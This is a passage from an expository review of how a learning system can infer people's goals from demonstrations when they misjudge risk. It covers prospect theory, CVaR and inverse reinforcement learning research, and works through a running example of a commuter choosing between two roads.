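The estimates come from 25 graduate students. A computer showed them a gamble, including its probabilities and average outcome, and asked them to choose between it and various sure amounts. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance as equivalent to losing $84. The results followed a fourfold pattern:

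| | Probability of 0.1 or less | Probability of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Risk-seeking in 78% of choices | Risk-averse in 88% |
| Losses | Risk-averse in 80% | Risk-seeking in 87% |

All four tendencies appeared in 22 of the 25 students. No CVaR level can reproduce the bottom right cell. The CVaR of a 95% chance of losing $100 is at least $95 at every level, so someone who minimises CVaR would always rather lose $84 for certain.

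Individual answers were noisy. When students saw the same gamble in a later session, their two valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. They received a flat $25, so the losses were hypothetical, although Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real stakes made little difference. The true probabilities were on the screen, so a decision weight of 0.11 doesn't mean a person believes the chance is 11%.

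### The two roads under prospect theory

The commuter's safe road always costs 10, and the fast road costs 5, or 60 with probability 0.05. Suppose the commuter distorts the probabilities as the 1992 estimates suggest but leaves the costs alone. The crash gets a weight of 0.111 and the uneventful trip gets the remaining 0.889, so the fast road feels like

0.111 × 60 + 0.889 × 5 = 11.1.

The commuter takes the safe road, although the fast one costs only 7.75 on average.

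Adding the curved value function weakens this effect, because the exponent of 0.88 shrinks large losses the most. If the commuter counts every cost as a loss from zero, the fast road feels as bad as a certain cost of 10.3, and the commuter still slightly prefers the safe road. Loss aversion doesn't change this comparison because it multiplies the values of both roads by 2.25.

Loss aversion matters if the commuter is used to the safe road and takes its cost of 10 as the reference point. An uneventful trip on the fast road is then a gain of 5, and a crash is a loss of 50. With the same parameters, the fast road now feels as bad as a certain cost of 12.2. A learner that assumes the wrong reference point will misread the commuter's choices, even if it has every other number right.

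Real crashes are much rarer than one trip in 20, and the formula is least reliable for very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. For a chance of one in 10,000, the formula gives a weight about 17 times the true probability. If a driver ignores that chance, a learner that corrects for overweighting will make the driving more dangerous.

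### Correction by inversion

A learner can try to infer a person's real costs from their choices by modelling the distortion. It first picks a formula for the distortion, such as the weighting function above, without fixing the formula's parameters. It then searches for the costs and parameters that together best predict the person's choices. Finally, it discards the distortion and plans with the inferred costs and the true probabilities.

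For example, suppose the learner knows every cost except that of a crash, and a varying toll changes the cost of the safe road. The commuter switches to the fast road when the safe road costs more than 11.13. After the council cuts the chance of a crash to 1%, the commuter switches at 7.18. A risk-neutral learner would infer a crash cost of 128 from the first switch and 223 from the second. A learner that also fits the weighting function can fit both switches with a crash cost of 60 and a δ of 0.69. It then computes the fast road's average cost at the original crash risk as 7.75 and recommends the fast road whenever the safe road costs more.

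The learner needs the true probabilities to measure how the demonstrator distorts them. It also needs the right family of distortions and enough varied choices to fit it, because any error in the assumed distortion makes the recovered costs wrong. Suppose an unbiased commuter switches roads when the safe road costs 7.75, but the learner assumes the 1992 median distortion parameter of 0.69. It will infer that a crash costs about 30, half the true figure. When the safe road costs 10, the learner will then keep choosing the fast road until the chance of a crash reaches 20%, although the fast road stops being worthwhile at 9%.

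Discarding the distortion makes sense only if it is a mistake by the person's own standards. The next section covers whether a learner can test this assumption. Even if it is a mistake, a learner should discard it only when acting for the person, not when predicting what they will do.

### Robots that expect people to be biased

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) compares two models for predicting which action a person will choose. The "noisy rational" model applies the same exponential choice rule as Singh and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method to each action's average reward. The "risk-aware" model applies that rule to each action's value under cumulative prospect theory instead.

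In the first study, 30 people answered an online survey about returning a rental car. In the scenario, they were approaching a yellow light and could either stop and incur a late fee or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time allowed (eight seconds or unlimited) and the information given. Some questions stated the chance, some reported that the light had turned red for 19 of 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure.

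Most people stopped in every condition, including when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was better on average. Both models predicted behaviour about equally well at 95%, but the risk-aware model did much better at 5%. In that model, people stopped because they overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But where the question gave no probability, a driver who stopped may just have assumed that a red light was likely, rather than distorting a probability they had been given.

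The second study involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower. Ten others then worked with the robot in a laboratory and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The participants also rated the work as more efficient, but their preference for this robot fell just short of statistical significance.

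These results show that anticipating caution can help a robot cooperate, but they are weaker evidence for prospect theory. With two actions, the noisy rational model can never assign a probability above one half to the action with the lower average reward. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the online tower choices and scored them on those same choices, so a model flexible enough to favour the stable tower was bound to score higher. With the 1992 median parameters, prospect theory predicts the opposite choice. The unstable tower is then worth about 22.8 guaranteed points, because people tend to overweight a 20% chance of winning. Giving up one point on average for a guaranteed result may also be a sensible preference, and it is a small bias at most.

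In a third study, 17 people played two maze games. Each game had a 5% chance of placing them in a different maze from the likely one, with different rewards. The researchers fitted each person's parameters on one game and tested them by predicting that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model did better overall, by a statistically significant margin. Consistent with the fourfold pattern, 12 of the 17 people in the test game chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, and 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10 points.

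In all three studies, the robot had to know the rewards and probabilities. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the danger that the extra parameters will overfit when data are scarce. The cup-stacking robot also did not need to correct anyone's bias, since its job was to help build whichever tower the person wanted. A robot stacking cups alone and only for points should build the unstable tower.

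### Applying prospect theory to prediction errors

Most of those choices involved a single decision. For longer sequences, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the expert as an agent that learns by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The agent estimates the total future cost of each action in each state. After each step, it compares this estimate with the cost it has just incurred plus its estimate for the next state. The difference is the prediction error, and ordinary Q-learning adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of this error.

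In the risk-sensitive version, the agent first passes the error through a prospect-theory value function. The reference point is then the agent's own expectation, so a cost counts as a loss only if it is worse than expected. Suppose bad surprises move the estimate 2.25 times as much as good ones of the same size, and the exponent is 1. The estimate q for the fast road settles where the two pulls cancel:

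0.95 × (q − 5) = 0.05 × 2.25 × (60 − q).

This gives q = 10.8, so the agent takes the safe road. A risk-neutral driver who believed the chance of a crash was 10.6% would have the same estimate.

If the exponent is 0.88, as in the 1992 estimates, q falls to 9.5 and the agent takes the fast road. Under the full 1992 theory, the agent preferred the safe road, whether the reference point was zero or 10, because that theory also inflates the chance of a crash. Ratliff and Mazumdar include no separate weighting function. Their model can reproduce the effect of one when an action has only two outcomes, but the loss-aversion factor then has to represent both loss aversion and probability weighting.

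The learner sees the expert's states and actions, knows the costs and the environment's dynamics, and estimates the exponents and the weights on good and bad surprises.

1. The program guesses the parameters and repeats the Q-learning update until the estimates stop changing.
2. It predicts the expert's choices, giving lower-cost actions higher probabilities.
3. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the recorded actions.
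4. It moves the parameters in the direction that makes those actions more probable, and starts again.

The third step is difficult because every estimate depends on the estimates for later states. Ratliff and Mazumdar proved that the required derivatives exist for almost all parameter values and that the program can find them by another repeated update. The ordinary prospect-theory curve doesn't satisfy their conditions when its exponent is below 1, because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, so they shift it slightly to make the slope there finite. The search can still stop at a poor solution, so they start from several random guesses and keep the best result.

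The first test of the method used simulated agents crossing a grid. An agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. One final square was worth +1 and another −1, and the squares along the way were worth +0.1 or −0.1. The agents' parameters ranged from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. The method reproduced each agent's most likely path from 1,000 trajectories per agent. With the modified curve, the total variation distance between the true and learned action probabilities averaged 0.010 to 0.013 across the grid.

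The learner could also do fairly well with the wrong model. When the agent followed prospect theory and the learner assumed an exponential curve, the average distance rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the learner still found the agent's most likely path. A good match in behaviour is therefore limited evidence that the learner has modelled the agent's attitude to risk correctly.

In a second test, simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower price. Ratliff and Mazumdar used Uber travel times and prices for a 5 a.m. journey in Washington, D.C., where the price multiplier ranged from 1 to 2.2. Waiting made the ride less satisfying, and passengers who waited too long had to take it at whatever price applied. The average distance between the true and learned choice probabilities was again about 0.01. Because the passengers were simulated, the test shows that the method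 can recover behaviour that fits its own model, but not whether real passengers behave that way.

### How much should the learner assume?

Ratliff and Mazumdar criticise the coherent-risk method of Majumdar and colleagues for not separating the expert's reward from how the expert makes decisions. They argue that their own parameters are easier to interpret because each one describes sensitivity to risk or aversion to losses. A regulator could use these parameters to predict how people would respond to a new price or rule.

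The criticism is fair in that an envelope doesn't show whether a driver is loss-averse, misinformed or worried about ambiguity. But Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid the separation problem by giving their learner the rewards, while Singh and colleagues attempted the harder task of inferring both the cost weights and the envelope. The journal version, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019), describes the coherent-risk work as promising and drops the complaint about separation.

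The envelope can have almost any shape, which suits an expert whose caution follows no known formula, but the method assumes that the expert obeys the coherence axioms. Prospect theory allows the same person to seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, but it requires the learner to assume a particular curve and reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar set the reference point to zero in their tests, and in the journal version they leave estimating it to future work.

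### Treating mistakes as noise

Many methods for learning from imperfect people assume that people usually mean to do the right thing but sometimes slip, and use no theory of bias. Confidence weighting, a simple version of this idea, is behaviour cloning in which each demonstrated action has a weight between 0 and 1, and actions with higher weights influence the learner more.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes methods that set the weights using labels. A person labels some demonstrations as expert or novice, and the program extends the labels to the rest. Without labels, some methods give more weight to states where the teachers act consistently. Others use the previous version of the learned policy to set the weights, which favours the most common action and gradually removes occasional slips, such as the commuter's missed turnings.

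Sagheb and Losey point out that all these methods can only copy or ignore what the teacher did. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the learner choose a nearby action that the teacher may have intended. They model each demonstrated action as the intended action plus a random error.

1. For each recorded action, the program samples alternatives within a distance Δ.
2. It weights the alternatives by how probable the current policy makes them.
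3. It adjusts the policy to make the heavily weighted alternatives more probable still, and repeats the last two steps.

The policy becomes more confident in one action near each demonstration. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, the learner also tends to settle on a simple rule that passes close to most of the data. The method is ordinary behaviour cloning when Δ is zero, but if Δ is too large, the learner can ignore the demonstrations and learn a simple but wrong rule. For actions scaled to a standard size, Sagheb and Losey recommend values of Δ from 0.2 to 0.5, with higher values for less skilled teachers.

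The Counter-BC experiments used demonstrations from 20 people in three simulated tasks, and an existing dataset from six people for a robot-arm task. Counter-BC generally did better than ordinary behaviour cloning and three other methods. The same 20 people also used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes each. After training on samples of this data, the arm hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with the other methods. The tasks mainly tested skill and attention, so a typical mistake was to miss the puck.

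Counter-BC was also usually best in tests with simulated teachers, which covered three kinds of random error. A method that favours common actions sometimes did better when the teacher acted perfectly apart from occasional random errors. All three kinds of error were centred on the best action, so none of the simulated teachers had a systematic bias.

### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

In the earlier example of following another car, the best gap is 3 if the true chance of braking is 0.3. A risk-neutral driver who acts as if the chance were 0.5 aims for a gap of 5, and imperfect control of the pedals adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n independent recordings then has an expected squared error of

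2² + 1²/n.

The error is 5 with one recording, 4.01 with 100, and just above 4 with a million, because more recordings shrink the random part but not the bias. Adding more drivers helps only if their biases differ and cancel out. If they all overestimate the chance of braking in the same way, their average gap is still 5.

Confidence weighting can make the bias worse. A driver who always keeps a gap of about 5 is consistent, so a method that treats consistency as a sign of skill will give this biased driver the most weight. If some drivers judge the odds correctly and keep a gap of 3, a method that favours common behaviour will discount them when they are outnumbered. Labels may not help, since a labeller with the same bias would consider the longer gap safer and rate it more highly.

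Counter-BC could consider a gap of 3 if Δ were large enough, but it wouldn't favor that gap, because always keeping a gap of 5 is just as simple a rule and is closer to the data. To find the better gap, the learner needs information that the recorded gaps don't contain, such as the true chance of braking and how bad each outcome is.

Human choices about risk contain both random error and systematic bias. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave unstable answers to individual gambles, yet nearly all of them showed the same fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. The models of Kwon et al. and of Ratliff and Mazumdar combine a prospect-theory distortion with random choice, so an occasional random error doesn't have to change the estimate of the bias.

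## Can a biased judgement of risk be told apart from a real preference?

A learner should discard a distortion only after establishing that it is a mistake and not something the demonstrator wants. At least three explanations fit the commuter who drives the safe road every morning at a cost of 10, although the fast road appears to have a lower average cost.

- The commuter knows the odds and minimises CVaR at α = 0.1, which is 32.5 for the fast road.
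- The commuter wants the lowest average cost but overweights the 5% chance of a crash, so the fast road feels like 11.1.
- The commuter wants the lowest average cost and weighs the odds correctly, but a crash would cost them 120 and not 60, perhaps because of an old back injury. The fast road then costs 10.75 on average.

A machine that drives for the commuter should act differently in each case. The table shows what it should do now and if the council improves the fast road, cutting the chance of a crash to 1%.

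| Explanation | Crash chance 5% | Crash chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises CVaR | Safe road | Safe road |
| Overweights crashes | Fast road | Fast road |
| A crash costs 120 | Safe road | Fast road |

More observations help to some extent. At 1%, the commuter who minimises CVaR would stay on the safe road, and the other two would switch to the fast one. The learner could tell those two apart by seeing choices at many different tolls and odds, provided that the overweighting follows a known formula.

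We could not tell from any number of such choices whether the formula describes an error or a preference. On these roads, minimising CVaR at α = 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of a crash by ten, capped at 1. A risk-neutral commuter who overestimates the probability in exactly this way would make the same choice as a CVaR minimiser who judges it correctly, at every toll and every probability.

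The learner's model may also leave out the real reason for a choice. Suppose the commuter takes the safe road because it passes their child's school, but the model doesn't include the school. The learner will attribute the choice to the risk of a crash. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can absorb a person's beliefs and constraints when the model omits relevant states.

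### Why behaviour doesn't determine goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the most general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a cost or reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and limits on thinking ahead. The learner must split the person's behaviour into these two parts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so that any difficulty is not due to a shortage of data.

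For any behaviour and any goals, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour given those goals. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, a commuter who always takes the safe road might prefer to crash but take that road out of a habit that the preference doesn't affect.

A learner that accepts every such explanation can't act on the person's behalf with any confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the learner does, some possible goal makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret. Regret is how much worse the learner does than the best policy for that goal. For example, if the reward for taking each of two roads could be anything from −1 to 1, choosing the wrong road could lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the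 expected regret to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and give three explanations that fit any behaviour at all:

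- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose the worst action by that standard.

Each of these is almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the person's behaviour, so a program can compute the behaviour from the shortest one and then attach one of these empty goals with a few more instructions.

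Reversing an explanation also takes only a few instructions. If the data fit a commuter who wants low costs and overweights crashes, they fit equally well a commuter who wants high costs, overweights crashes, and pursues the opposite of what they want. A machine that used the reversed explanation would look for the most expensive route.

These proofs need only a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the empty ones. They point to how much detail a full account of human bias would need, how much people disagree about what is irrational, and how long philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method. These arguments suggest that the accepted explanation would be complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so that explanation could still be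 the shortest way to generate it.

The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it still allows a simplicity prior to favour one explanation strongly. Two explanations count as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter one about a thousand times as likely. The proof doesn't show which explanation would be shorter.

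Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. To agree, they must share assumptions about what people want and how they reason, and they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. Even the modest assumption that people rarely do the opposite of what they want would rule out the reversed commuter.

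### Assuming that the beliefs or the goals are known

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from people's choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calculates that with ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten free probabilities, while the preferences, beliefs and discount factor behind it amount to 211 numbers. The survey also describes a reward that only restates the behaviour. A learner that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability fits the behaviour perfectly, but its predictions can fail when the environment changes.

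Economists usually address this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate the probabilities from data and infer the preferences, but the assumption rules out misjudged risk. A learner that made this assumption about the commuter who overweights crashes would infer that a crash costs them more than 105.

The reverse strategy is to assume the goals are known and infer the beliefs. The survey cites work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be expected to want to win. The researchers used the directions in which players served to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chance of winning. Few everyday tasks have such a clear goal.

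*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) uses the same strategy to infer what a driver fails to notice. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may accept the risk of slipping, may underestimate it, or may not have considered the ice at all. In the paper's model, drivers plan well but use a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects. They are more likely to include an object if ignoring it would lead to a bad plan, but habit also affects what they include. For example, a driver may ignore ice after years in a warm climate. The learner is given the cost function and looks for the habits that make the recorded driving most probable.

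Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trajectories each. The method was good at estimating a driver's habit of ignoring traffic cones, where the penalty for a collision was 10, but worse at estimating the same habit for parked cars, where the penalty was 100. When ignoring an object would be disastrous, the simulated drivers nearly always attended to it whatever their habits, so their behaviour contained little evidence of the habit. This suggests that a driver's most dangerous blind spots may be the hardest to find. The researchers also applied the method to scenes from real traffic recordings, but they again inferred the attention of artificial agents.

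Observing a person in several environments can narrow down their goals if the learner knows how they plan. These observations don't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's empty explanations, because a planner whose actions don't depend on the person's goals can produce the observed behaviour in every environment.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a demonstrator's bias instead of choosing a particular one in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

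A neural network represents the planner, taking a map and a set of rewards and producing a policy. Its structure imitates value iteration, a standard method that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating estimates of future reward. Training can adjust the network, with the rewards fixed, until it reproduces the demonstrator's actions, or adjust the rewards with the network fixed.

Both algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Algorithm 1 also assumes that the designer knows the demonstrator's goals in some of those tasks.

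1. The program trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, so that it learns how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions.
2. It freezes the network and finds the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's actions in 1,000 other tasks.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

1. The program trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent on 7,000 random tasks.
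2. It freezes the network and makes a first estimate of the rewards in 8,000 tasks that the demonstrator has performed.
3. It adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's actions better.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators on small grids where moves could slip sideways and seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. An overconfident one overestimated the chance of each move's most likely result, so it took short routes beside dangerous squares, while an underconfident one made long detours. Another planned only a few steps ahead, and two discounted the future in a way that let small nearby rewards tempt them. The other six were noisy versions of these.

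The researchers computed the best policy for the rewards each algorithm inferred and measured that policy's true score as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network on an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then inferred the rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
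| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Easily tempted, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But for the four demonstrators that misjudged risk, Algorithm 2 only roughly matched or slightly beat the better of the two assumptions, and Algorithm 1 never beat it. The main benefit for these demonstrators was that the designer didn't have to know which assumption to make. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming an optimal demonstrator works well because a learner can score highly in these grids by finding the best square and staying there. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether the learner understood how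 the demonstrator weighed the dangers on the way.

The starting point of Algorithm 2 was essential. When Shah and colleagues removed the first two steps and trained the network and rewards together from scratch, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a learner can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the goals.

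Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed and argue that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while Algorithms 1 and 2 scored 86.9% and 88.5%. The exact planner also scored 97.5% with the overconfident demonstrator and 98.9% with the underconfident one, even though it assumed they had no bias. But it was very sensitive to noise, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was only 71.9%, below both learned planners. So the network's inaccuracy was a bigger problem than a wrong model of the demonstrator when demonstrators were consistent, but a smaller one with many of the noisy demonstrators.

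They conclude that agents will need a middle ground between learning from data and using known human biases, at least for the foreseeable future. They also acknowledge that people's biases may vary by task, and that they tested no real people.

### What a wrong model costs

If designers have to assume some model of human error, they need to know how accurate it must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

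The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed. However small the allowed difference between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour, some hypothetical person within that limit will lead the learner to a reward function whose squared error is more than half the maximum possible. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

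The encouraging result requires behaviour to respond to the reward parameters in a regular way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

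(2/c) × the average divergence between the real and assumed policies,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar landing game, with both simulated and human data, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

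For rare dangers, c can be very small. Suppose a noisy commuter takes the safe road on half of all mornings, while the learner's model, given the true cost of a crash, would predict 43%. The learner raises its estimate of that cost until its prediction matches the commuter's behaviour. If the commuter is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a road whose average cost is lower by 1, and crashes happen on 5% of trips, the estimate is about 5.6 too high. If crashes happen on one trip in a thousand, the same mismatch makes it about 282 too high, because the cost of a crash has so little effect on the average.

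Most models of noisy choice use the exponential rule from earlier sections. Its rationality parameter, β, controls how consistently a person picks the better option. Designers often just set β to 1, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues recommend estimating it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their experiments gave each person a known goal, asked for feedback based on that goal, and chose the β that best explained the answers. The learner then used this value to infer the person's unknown goals.

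They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, their true goals remain among the likeliest explanations at any β. But if they make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true goals shrinks exponentially as β rises. When the true cost of a crash is 60, the safe road that the commuter chooses is worse by 2.25 on average. The learner gives that choice a probability of 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.095 at β = 1, but less than one in a billion at β = 10. A learner that assumes a high β will therefore reject the person's true goals after one mistake.

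In simulations, fitting β improved inference even when people had systematic biases that the model didn't include, and Ghosal and colleagues report the same for a user study. But a low β only makes the learner slower to draw conclusions, and gives it no information about which way the person errs. At β = 0.1, one morning on the safe road favours a crash cost of 120 over the true 60 by odds of 1.17 to 1. After 100 such mornings, the odds are more than five million to one. Lowering β therefore protects the learner much better when it has seen a few biased choices than when it has seen many.

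### When bias makes people easier to understand

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when a learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than it started with. A learner that assumed the right type of bias did better, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one, if the learner knows the bias. A perfectly rational person may do the same thing under many different goals. For example, a risk-neutral commuter takes the fast road whether a crash costs 60 or 90, because both are below the break-even value of 105. A noisy commuter with β = 1 takes the safe road on about 10% of mornings if a crash costs 60 and 32% if it costs 90, so how often they take it indicates how bad a crash would be.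 Consistent biases can have the same effect. In one of the paper's driving examples, a rational driver merges behind another car whatever their preferred speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like to go fast.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in random environments with ten states, giving the learner up to 30 of the person's actions at a time. Seven of the eight, at their best settings, allowed better inference than perfect rationality. A tendency to exaggerate the chance of good outcomes helped most. The exception was a value curve based on prospect theory, which is a reason for caution when learning about risk. However, the version they tested left the probabilities undistorted, so the result doesn't cover the overweighting of rare crashes.

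Chan and colleagues simulated the people in this study, and the learner knew the exact form and strength of their biases. They explain that they couldn't use real people because nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check the learner's answer. The same problem applies to every method in this field that claims to separate goals from biases.

Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to work out what is best for them. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In their example, a gym membership costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 one step later. Suppose the person divides amounts one step away by two and amounts two steps away by three. From home,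 the plan has a net cost of 1 + 16/2 − 30/3 = −1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising has a net cost of 16 − 30/2 = 1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate proved that, even if the learner knows how such people discount, their behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the policy that would be best for them.

### Declaring how wrong people may be

A designer who doesn't know the form of a bias may still be able to put an upper bound on its size. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the designer to state how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour could be. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

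Suppose the designer declares that the commuter's choice of the safe road is at most 3 worse than the best choice on average, which leaves any crash cost of at least 45 possible. A neighbour with the same costs takes the fast road, and the designer declares that this is at most 1 worse than the best choice, which rules out costs above 125. The true cost of 60 lies between 45 and 125. If the designer had trusted the commuter more and declared a limit of 1 instead of 3, the learner would have ruled out every cost below 85, including the true one.

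Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour, the set can approach the one that an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is close to optimal. In experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model, the method did better than the alternatives they tried. But some uninformative reward functions can remain, such as one that values everything equally, so the learner needs another rule to choose among those that remain. In the commuter's case, the remaining range of 45 to 125 doesn't determine which road is better, because the answer changes at 105.

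Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on human judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each judgement. A language model estimates how likely the person's preferred answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and training gives less weight to judgements that it rates as more likely to be biased. The resulting models chose biased answers less often, even when most of the training judgements were biased. The test questions, such as probability problems, had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. Someone judging the commuter's caution would have no such answer to check it against.

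### Is caution a mistake at all?

One argument for treating risk aversion as an error relies on repetition. Over 250 mornings, the safe road costs 2,500. The fast road costs about 1,940 on average, and if crashes are independent, its CVaR at α = 0.1 for the whole year is only about 2,300, because good and bad mornings mostly average out. A commuter who minimised CVaR over the year would therefore take the fast road every day, while one who minimised it separately each morning would take the safe road and incur about 560 more in cost a year on average. But this argument assumes that the year's cost is just the sum of each morning's cost. If a crash can leave the commuter unable to work or drive again, later mornings can't make up for it, and caution on each trip makes more sense.

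Another objection is that minimising CVaR violates a standard principle of rational choice, one of the axioms that Ellsberg's urns challenge. Under this principle, outcomes that would be the same whatever a person chooses shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a storm that would cost the commuter 60 on either road. The worst tenth of cases then consists entirely of storms, so both roads have a CVaR of 60. The commuter no longer has a reason to avoid the fast road, even though the storm affects both roads equally. Defenders of the principle consider this change of preference irrational. Someone who cares about the worst outcomes overall can reply that the fast road no longer makes those outcomes worse.

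People disagree about such cases even after thinking about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate the same principle. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner can't settle the matter just by asking people whether their own choices are rational, since the answer may depend on how it presents the question.

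There is much less disagreement about false beliefs. The commuter who thinks 15% of trips end in a crash is wrong on all of these views. A designer who doesn't want to take sides on risk aversion could therefore correct the commuter's beliefs and leave their attitude to risk alone. But the designer can't tell from past trips whether the commuter would still take the safe road if they knew the true odds.

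## How can a learner be safer than its demonstrations?

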